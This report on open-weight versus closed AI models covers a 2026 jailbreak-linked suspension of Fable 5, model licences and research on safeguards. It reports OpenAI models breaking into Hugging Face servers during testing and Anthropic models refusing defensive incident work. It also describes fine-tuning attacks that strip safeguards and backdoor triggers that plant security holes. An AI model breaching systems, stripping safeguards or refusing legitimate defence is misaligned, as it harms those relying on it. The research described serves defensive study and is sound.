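Open-weight models can account for a large share of tokens but a much smaller share of revenue. Companies increasingly send simple tasks to cheap models and keep expensive ones for hard problems, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic’s Flagship Model Struggles Against Cheaper Competition*. If open-weight models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, 69% of the tokens would bring in only about 26% of the revenue. That would still be a serious loss for closed labs, which kept 96% of revenue in 2025. Splitting the work this way also gives customers more leverage, because they already have an open-weight model in service.

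### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an unexpected order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains, the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

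The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known security flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on to the authorities, according to a report in The Hill cited by MarketScale.

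Anthropic retrained the filter that was supposed to catch such requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Washington also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI did not release it generally until 9 July. Customers kept access to OpenAI's older models, but a European bank that had signed up with both labs as a precaution would have been unable to use the newest model from either at the same time, because both labs answer to the same government.

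Within three days of the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). Shares linked to Chinese open-weight labs rose sharply on the following Monday, according to 李. Yash Patel, who runs the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more in the past month from businesses wanting several suppliers than in the whole year before.

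Customers' actual response seems to have been more modest. Anthropic's other models kept working, and according to the IT168 headline, the ban came just 72 hours after Fable 5's release, so most customers could presumably return to whatever they had been using the week before. The episode is therefore a weak test of how a company would manage if it lost a model it had depended on for two years, or lost all American models at once.

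Few companies had prepared for anything worse. In an interview for *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously. He said no alternative was ready and Mistral still trailed the American labs. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. The executives in the article talk about reducing their dependence over time, but none describes using an open-weight model to get better terms from Anthropic.

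Anthropic's sales don't suggest that many customers left. Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, according to Patience. Growth slowed from about 147% the quarter before, but price cuts and the company's size could explain that as easily as the suspension.

### Selling business continuity

Mistral has used the episode to promote its models. Four days after Fable 5 returned, *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported Arthur Mensch's warning that closed models give their providers leverage over customers, and noted that the warning was also a pitch for Mistral. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Guillaume Lample presented Large 4 in similar terms in October. When the weights came out, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in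 finance, manufacturing and regulated industries such as healthcare. Stock has a commercial interest in saying this, but his account is easy to believe after the events of June.

In one respect, Mistral can provide continuity of service more easily than it can push down prices. An open-weight model has to be nearly as good as Fable to lower Fable's price, but it only has to be good enough at handling records to keep a hospital's records department running during a cut-off. Mistral's benchmark ranking therefore matters less for continuity.

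The value of this protection depends mostly on the customer's size. Suppose a company would lose $100,000 for every day without AI, and puts the chance of another 19-day cut-off at 2% a year. Its expected loss is $38,000 a year, less than it would cost to have an engineer keep a spare model working. A bank that would lose $5 million a day has an expected loss of $1.9 million a year, so a standby is probably well worth its cost. A smaller company could open an account with a host and occasionally test its most important tasks there, which costs much less but leaves it dependent on the host.

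That dependence matters because some of what Mistral sells does not protect customers from losing access. Stock says it is impossible to cut off access to a model once its weights are public. That is true of a downloaded copy, but access through Mistral's API can still be cut off, and a government order might force an American host to cut off foreign customers.

Stock also argues against relying on Chinese models, partly because they may become subject to export controls. By his own reasoning, such controls could stop a company from getting the next Chinese model but could not take away one it had already downloaded.

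## Licences and technical documents: who controls a model after it is downloaded

A customer that rents an open-weight model still depends on the company hosting it, and the publisher can keep some control over that company through the model's licence. Meta and Mistral have both done this with their newest large models.

### Who holds each power

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on the customer's own machines |
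|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access | Developer | Host, and sometimes the publisher | Customer |
| Changing or retiring a version | Developer | Host | Customer |
| Setting refusals | Developer | Publisher by default, but the host can change them | Publisher by default, but the customer can change them |
| Seeing the data | Developer | Host | Customer |
| Logging use | Developer | Host | Customer |
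| Fixing faults | Developer | Host, usually by installing a new version from the publisher | Customer, usually in the same way |
| Fine-tuning | Customer, if the developer offers it | Customer, if the host offers it | Customer |

A closed lab can close an account or, as in June 2026, switch a model off for everyone because a government has told it to. A company that hosts an open-weight model can close accounts too. Many organisations that run their own copy rent the machines, and the owner of those machines could also shut them out, though they could take the weights elsewhere.

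**Changing or retiring a version.** Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 28 April 2026 and deprecated it on its own service on 31 October. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) directs customers to Large 4 for new integrations. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* also allow Mistral to discontinue, with six months' notice, products that a partner company serves from its own machines. A clinic that tested Medium 3.5 on its records can keep using that exact version if it has downloaded the weights.

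The publisher's training determines what a downloaded model refuses at first. Mistral used to leave most of these decisions to its users. In 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* said the company's open models were "not tuned for safety" so that users could develop moderation for their own purposes. Large 4 and Muse Spark Open come with more refusals built in, though an operator can still try to change them.

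Who can see a customer's data depends largely on who runs the model. Mistral's terms for its own service, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, let it use customers' data to run and debug its products and, in some cases, to train models. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many AI models, charges less for Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.2 if customers let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. Renting a model from a cloud company keeps the data away from the developer, but the cloud company could still see it. In a 2024 version of its *Terms of Service* for such platforms, Mistral said it could not access customers' data and made the cloud provider responsible for security. Only customers who run the model on their own machines can keep their data entirely in-house, and even they send some of it out if the model uses web search or other outside tools.

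**Logging use.** Any customer can record its own requests to a model, and a bank may have to. A customer that runs the model on its own machines also decides whether anyone else has a record. This protects a law firm's confidential work, but it means a fraudster leaves no log for a closed lab's investigators to find.

An operator running a downloaded model has to install each correction itself, but it can also fine-tune the model on any data it likes. Closed labs and hosts that sell fine-tuning decide which models and methods to offer, and can reject a customer's training data.

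### What it takes to run a model alone

These powers are of little use to someone who can't run the model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up about 1,630 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 bits reduces that to 816 gigabytes, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to about 410, but rounding can make the model somewhat less accurate. The machine also needs memory for the text it is working on.

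Two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each together have 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 8-bit version of the model but not the 16-bit one. Apple ran the model on such a pair at about 25 tokens a second. The machines start at $22,299 each, or about $44,600 for two, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The extra memory has become so expensive that two 256-gigabyte machines cost less than one with 512 (Pandey, 2026, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*). Two of the smaller machines could in principle hold a 4-bit copy, with about 100 gigabytes to spare, for less than $22,299.

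At 25 tokens a second, the model generates text faster than most people read, which is fast enough for one person but not for a department. Running day and night for a single user, it would produce about 2.2 million tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, a roughly comparable model, so the same amount of text would cost about $4.50. At that rate the two larger machines would take 27 years to pay for themselves. Counting input tokens would shorten this, but probably not by enough to make the desktops cheaper, so people who buy them for this purpose are paying for privacy and control.

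Large 4 needs a data centre. According to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the standard version requires eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a compressed one requires four GB300s. Its predecessor was not much easier to run, since even a compressed Large 3 took a server with eight chips, as eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* reports. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* gives a rough idea of the cost. It offers two of Nvidia's older H200 chips, enough for Mistral Small 4, at $10 an hour. At that rate, eight would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 for a year of continuous use, and the newer chips presumably cost more. The catalogue also offers a 24-billion-weight Mistral model on one chip for $2.75 an hour, and a later revision of Mistral 7B for 80 cents an hour.

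An individual can therefore run Muse Glimmer at home, and a small firm with sensitive documents can run Muse Spark Open, though slowly. A bank or ministry can run Large 4 for its whole staff. Most small companies that want a model of that size will have to use a host, so the middle column of the table applies to them.

Fine-tuning a large model needs even more memory. A standard method that adjusts every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the training software stores corrections and running averages as well as the weight itself. For Muse Spark Open that comes to about 13,000 gigabytes, nearly thirteen times what the two large desktops hold. A method called LoRA, which PyTorch supports in its TorchTitan training software, needs less memory because it freezes the published weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The operator must still hold the full model in memory,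 but can rent the machines for a few days and then run the result on smaller ones.

### What the licences allow

Mistral has attached different terms to each of its last three flagships, and Meta changed its terms between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, which were released about two months apart. Medium 3.5 uses a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Large 4 has its own licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License.

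| Licence | Who may use the model in-house for free | Who may sell access to it for free | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Large 3, Muse Glimmer) | Anyone | Anyone | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| Modified MIT (Medium 3.5) | Companies with revenue of up to $20 million in the preceding month | The same companies | Pass on the notices |
| Mistral Ecosystem (Large 4) | Anyone outside the model-hosting business | Nobody | Pass on the notice |
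| Muse Model License (Muse Spark Open) | Anyone, except for barred uses | Hosts with revenue of up to $20 million over 12 months | Show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label; no military or critical infrastructure uses |

Apache 2.0 gives an operator the most security. Its grant of copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, and it sets no limit on the size or purpose of the user. (A separate permission to use the publisher's patents ends if the operator sues somebody for patent infringement over the model.)

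The revenue limit makes the modified MIT licence far more restrictive than its name suggests. The row above is based on Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License*, which came with the coding model Devstral 2. A company above the limit has no rights under the licence, even to run the model internally. It can ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral "may grant you at its sole discretion", or use Mistral's hosted service. The limit also covers versions that other people have modified. Because the limit applies to revenue in the preceding month, a growing company could have the right to run the model in March and lose it in April.

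A bank that would lose $5 million for every day without AI is certainly above that limit. Large customers like this have the most bargaining power to gain from an alternative and the best reason to keep a standby, but they need Mistral's permission to use Medium 3.5 lawfully as that standby. Mistral's sales pitch in the autumn was about freedom from suppliers, but the spring licence for its flagship model gave large customers very little of that freedom.

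Large 4's licence fixes this problem. Cornelißen explains that companies of any size may use, change, retrain and share the model, and may build it into products they sell. But companies that run a "model as a service" business, directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence for any commercial use. A business counts as one if outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have significant control over the inputs, settings or training data. Passing requests on to a model someone else runs does not count. A company selling accounting software with Large 4 inside should be fine, but one whose customers can type anything into a chat box should probably ask Mistral first, because the licence doesn't define how much control counts as significant.

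Meta's licence exempts small hosts, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), but the exemption may not help many companies. Moonshot used a similar $20 million limit for Kimi K3, which Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* called "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

These terms weaken the competition between hosts that makes open weights a cheap fallback. Anyone can serve Large 3, but Mistral can decide who serves Large 4 commercially and charge them for it. Suppose, in the earlier example, that this charge adds 10 to the customer's cost of using the open model, reducing the value of that option from 60 to 50. The price of the closed model then rises from 25 to 30 under the Nash rule, and from 40 to 50 under the outside option principle. A customer that runs the model on its own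 servers avoids the charge.

Meta's licence bans the use of Muse Spark Open in critical infrastructure, which may exclude some of the organisations that most need uninterrupted access to a model. The US government's list of critical sectors includes energy, water, banking and healthcare. If the ban covers only the systems that control a power station or a dam, a hospital can still use the model for its records. If it covers everything those sectors do, many of the customers who worry most about being cut off can't rely on the model.

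Meta's older licences had their own exclusions. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. The Llama 4 terms, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, withheld the rights to multimodal models (those that accept images as well as text) from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both models Meta published as Llama 4 were multimodal, so an EU company could use a product that somebody else had built on Llama 4 but had no right to run the model itself. A government that counts on the next Meta release as its fallback could find that the licence excludes its country even though the weights are public.

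### What a licence can enforce

A licence is a legal permission and has no effect on how the file works, so Muse Spark Open will run on a military computer as well as on any other. To enforce the ban on military use, Meta would have to find out about the use, identify the user and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

Licence enforcement works reasonably well against companies that advertise the models they sell. A host has to tell customers which models it offers, so Mistral can find an unlicensed host of Large 4 with a web search, and a large cloud company will normally pay rather than risk a lawsuit. Enforcement works less well when the model is hidden inside a product. Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes how the coding company Cursor built a product with about a million users on Moonshot's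 Kimi K2.5, and the public learned which model it was only because an outside developer found out. Whether or not Cursor had permission, the case shows how hard it can be to detect a model inside a product, and use within a company is even harder to detect.

Licence terms do almost nothing to stop criminals. The first LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, but people who downloaded the leaked copy had never agreed to it. Someone planning fraud won't be put off by a breach of contract. A ban in an acceptable use policy shouldn't count as a safeguard against serious misuse, because it mainly gives the publisher grounds to act against a legitimate company and gives that company's lawyers a reason to reject the banned use.

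Licences restrain hosts, large companies and public bodies, the customers whose leverage the governance argument relies on, but they have almost no effect on the people who worry critics of that argument.

### Refusals during a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face servers during testing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's team tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to respond, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad.

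Refusals like these are hard to avoid. To investigate a break-in, a defender may ask a model to explain attack code or check whether the same attack works on another server, and an attacker would ask for the same things. A closed lab sees only the request, so it either refuses some defenders or helps some attackers. It can approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but that doesn't help a team that discovers during an incident that it hasn't been approved.

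The case is good evidence that a closed lab's rules can hinder a customer when it most needs help. It is weaker evidence for open weights in particular, since a closed model with looser rules might also have worked. Switching models was also much easier for Hugging Face than it would have been for a hospital under attack, because Hugging Face runs the main public library of open-weight models and its staff knew what was available and how to use it.

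Z.ai's model was useful because it did work that Anthropic's models wouldn't, and it would presumably have done much of the same work for an attacker. Mistral says Large 4 refuses malicious requests while handling defensive ones "without unnecessary refusals". In Mistral's chart, the model refuses about 97% of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But those requests come from public test sets of harmful prompts, which are probably easier to classify than the questions people ask during a real incident.

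### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some customers see a developer's continuing influence over its model as a problem. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

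The ruling is contested. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals judges were reviewing the government's assessment of a risk, so their decision is weak evidence of how likely a lab is to interfere with a military customer.

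The worry is still reasonable, because a developer that can update a model can change what it refuses, and a military planner can't rule out a change in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon ran the weights on its own machines, the publisher couldn't change that copy.

Meta's Muse Model License bans all military uses, so on paper it is stricter than the terms wanted by Anthropic, which objected to only two. But Meta can waive its ban, as it did for Llama in November 2024, when it made the model available to US defence agencies and their contractors. If an army used Muse Spark Open without permission, Meta could complain or sue, but it couldn't shut the model off.

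That is a gain for the government and possibly a loss for everyone else. People who favour open weights as a check on power usually mean the power of companies, but in this dispute a closed lab was trying to limit what a government could do. If the Pentagon had already depended on a downloaded model of the same quality, Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would have had no effect. Whether that is good depends on whether one trusts elected governments and courts more than a company to set such limits, and people who distrust both will find little comfort in either arrangement.

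### What the operator takes on

An operator that takes over the developer's powers also has to do much of the developer's work. Mistral has said that it has found since the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it plans to strengthen the model's protections over the coming months. Cornelißen notes that people who run the weights themselves will get these improvements only if they install new versions.

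Installing a new version can take a lot of work, because an operator that has fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the fine-tuning, rerun its tests and check that its prompts still work. It also has less reason to update if the new version mainly protects other people, since the model will do the operator's own work no better and may refuse more of it. Delaying a software update usually exposes the company itself, but here much of the risk falls on others. The operator also has to keep updating the surrounding software, including the program that loads the weights and answers requests, which can have ordinary security holes.

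If something goes wrong, the operator can't expect the publisher to pay. Mistral AI provides its model "as is" and disclaims liability for any damages, and Apache 2.0 has similar terms. Mistral's disclaimer extends to "noninfringement", so the company doesn't promise that the model is free of other people's intellectual property. If the model reproduces a copyrighted article in a bank's newsletter, the bank has to deal with the claim alone. A large customer can negotiate better terms in a paid contract, but it then depends on a supplier again.

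The operator also can't be sure what it has downloaded. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that someone could adjust a model's behaviour so that it leaked a company's secrets. He was arguing against Chinese models, but the risk also applies to weights from Meta or Mistral. A developer, or anyone who tampers with its training data, could make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then insert a security hole into the code it writes. Nobody can find this by reading 816 billion numbers, and testing is unlikely to reveal it if the phrase is unusual. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possibilities, so testing a million random sequences would have a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

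Knowing what a model was trained on would help, but publishers rarely disclose it. Microsoft advertised Mistral Large 3 as "fully open", yet the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models by how much their developers disclose, found no information on the data behind the base model. Without it, operators can still measure how well the model does their tasks, but they can't trace an odd behaviour to its source or rule out one that hasn't appeared yet. Liesenfeld (2025) somewhat overstated the problem by arguing, on the day of the release, that proper evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without training-data information.

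Customers of closed labs face the same uncertainty, and their supplier can also change the model after they have tested it. A downloaded copy stays the same, and the operator can limit the damage it could do. A model on a machine with no outside connection can't send secrets anywhere, even if it was trained to. The danger grows when the operator gives it web access, passwords and permission to run code, all of which an agent needs to be useful. Many people also download compressed versions that volunteers have repackaged, and anyone who alters a model along the way can add behaviour that the publisher didn't put there. An operator can guard against this by downloading the model from the publisher's page and doing the compression itself.

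## Controlled experiments: whether safeguards last, and how much models help attackers

A licence can't stop anyone from retraining a model, so the only protections left in a criminal's copy are the ones the developer built into the weights. Researchers test how long these last by trying to break them. To find out how much harm an unprotected model could do, they give AI to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do at part of an attack.

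### Training a model to resist tampering

People with modest technical skill can remove the trained refusals from a downloaded model, so researchers have looked for safety training that would withstand attempts to remove it.

A well-known early method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and TAR adds training against simulated attacks. The training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this many times. The first results suggested that such safeguards lasted much longer than earlier ones.

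Later tests were less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best of them last only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure but appears to take it from this review, so it adds little independent support.

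Designers can easily overrate their own defences because they test them against a few attacks with fixed settings, whereas a real attacker can try many settings and needs only one that works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and searched 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. It excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model is not much use to a criminal. The most effective remaining attack pushed all 21 models above 0.74.

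TAR helped a little, lowering the worst score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. A company would be unlikely to release a model that had lost this much ability.

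Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models. None resisted the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, for that attack, it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this could stop a casual user, but only until somebody more skilled removes the safeguards and posts the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

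Operators can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the same tests, fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its record-keeping conventions should therefore then retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

One of the Mistral models in the study, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, had few safeguards to lose, scoring 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after it. The study did not test Muse Spark Open or Mistral Large 4, and most of the models it did test had 8 billion weights or fewer. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, though, since a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93.

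### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that refuses a question usually still has the answer in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep such answers out of the weights. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed biology documents that could help someone build a weapon.

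Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of terms common in such documents. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless, so the researchers removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

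O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so it would have been hard to tell knowledge from test-taking tricks on the original questions. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general tests.

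The team then tried to restore the missing biology by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The team left TAR out of the comparison because other teams had found that it resisted poorly and damaged unrelated abilities, and because it is expensive and delicate to apply.

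Ten thousand steps is still not very much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $170 at the Hugging Face price of $10 an hour for the pair. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think the real obstacle is getting good training material, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make even though they contain nothing truly dangerous. This obstacle would deter a lone amateur more than a government, and once somebody has assembled the material, others can copy it.

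Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This is a serious weakness because many people now run models as agents that search the web, although a person could also read an easily found passage without the model's help. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this at first, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

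The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, because they thought false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

The experiment tested only text models that had not been trained to follow instructions and were weaker than others of their size. Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. They are also unsure whether filtering would work for hacking, because attack and defence require so much of the same knowledge that removing one may remove the other. Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into producing it, possibly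 because a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid it.

Filtering has had mixed results in commercial models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual material, and O'Brien's team removed nearly all of it.

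Several other developers, including Meta, have said that they filter harmful material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed. In 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data, but left filtering for specific harms to future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, against a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. That was the highest score of 13 open-weight models, though four others were within about a point.

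Meta's Muse Glimmer, also in that comparison, refused 77% of high-risk biology requests, the most of any of the 13 models. Ten of them refused 36% or fewer. But all 13 scored at least 48% on the pathogen test. Muse Glimmer's safeguard is mostly a tendency to refuse, and anyone who removed it would have a model that beats the experts' reference score on the test.

### What nobody knows how to do yet

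Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern testing. There is no standard for how hard a tester should try to break a safeguard, and results depend heavily on the settings and training material. Most experiments cover fine-tuning, though people can alter a model in other ways, and few cover several methods at once. There may also be no training method that can make tampering expensive enough to matter. A defence that holds for several thousand training steps adds very little protection if an attacker can run those steps in minutes for tens of dollars.

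A developer could use a split deployment, in which users download most of the model's layers and the developer runs the rest on its own servers. The developer can then still switch the model off. This is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. Customers also lose the independence they want from open weights. Casper and colleagues suggest split deployment mainly as a stage before full release.

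Progress on tracing models might be more useful to Meta and Mistral commercially than for detecting criminal use. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one descends from the other. Mistral could use these tests to check whether a company had built its product on Large 4 without a licence, if it could get the company's weights. The tests would not reveal a model running on a criminal's own machine.

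According to Bengio and colleagues, evidence is still lacking on how well any of these safeguards would work against real attackers. Until that evidence exists, a cautious developer should assume that users can remove every safeguard in the weights, and should test what the model could do without them.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had its researchers make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, instead of reporting only how often it refused requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

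The altered model almost never refused a request, and it kept its general abilities. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower than o3 on the others. It exceeded the expert reference score on some written questions but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. It did worse than o3 at hacking.

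OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model because it examines what an attacker would actually have. It also gives an imperfect idea of the marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss but not the Chinese models they compared it with, so they probably overstated the risk it added. But somebody may find a better method after the release, so one team's best effort doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. OpenAI was also judging its own product by its own threshold.

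The result is also dated. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a model from early 2025, and by then it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology. The best open-weight models are now far more capable than gpt-oss was, and each needs its own test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Most developers rely on cheaper comparisons with other models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a research model from Meta's FAIR laboratory. On tests of virology and pathogens, the model scored no higher than other open models, which sounds reassuring, but it scored about as high as human experts. Neither comparison shows how much a person would gain from using the model. Researchers have to run trials with people to measure that.

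### Meta's trials of Llama 3

Uplift is how much more successful people are with a model than without it. Meta ran two uplift trials before it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

The first experiment, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), tested whether Llama 3 405B helps people hack. It involved 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. Each attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. The model made no significant difference to either group. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a companion paper, reports that attacks didn't seem much more successful with Llama 3 than with the open web alone.

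In the second trial, teams of two people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had Llama 3 and the internet, and others had only the internet. Specialists scored the plans and again found no significant difference between the two groups.

In the hacking trial, everyone worked first without the model and then with it, so practice should have made the second attack easier and made Llama look more useful than it was. Llama still made no significant difference, which is fairly good evidence that Llama 3 gave attackers little help, unless the second attack happened to be harder. The result is not evidence about Muse Spark Open, which came out more than two years later.

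### Novices and biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, three of which together represented the main steps in producing a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. About half the participants had only the internet. The rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all closed, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

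Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

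The main result is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a tenfold effect on a typical task very unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling.

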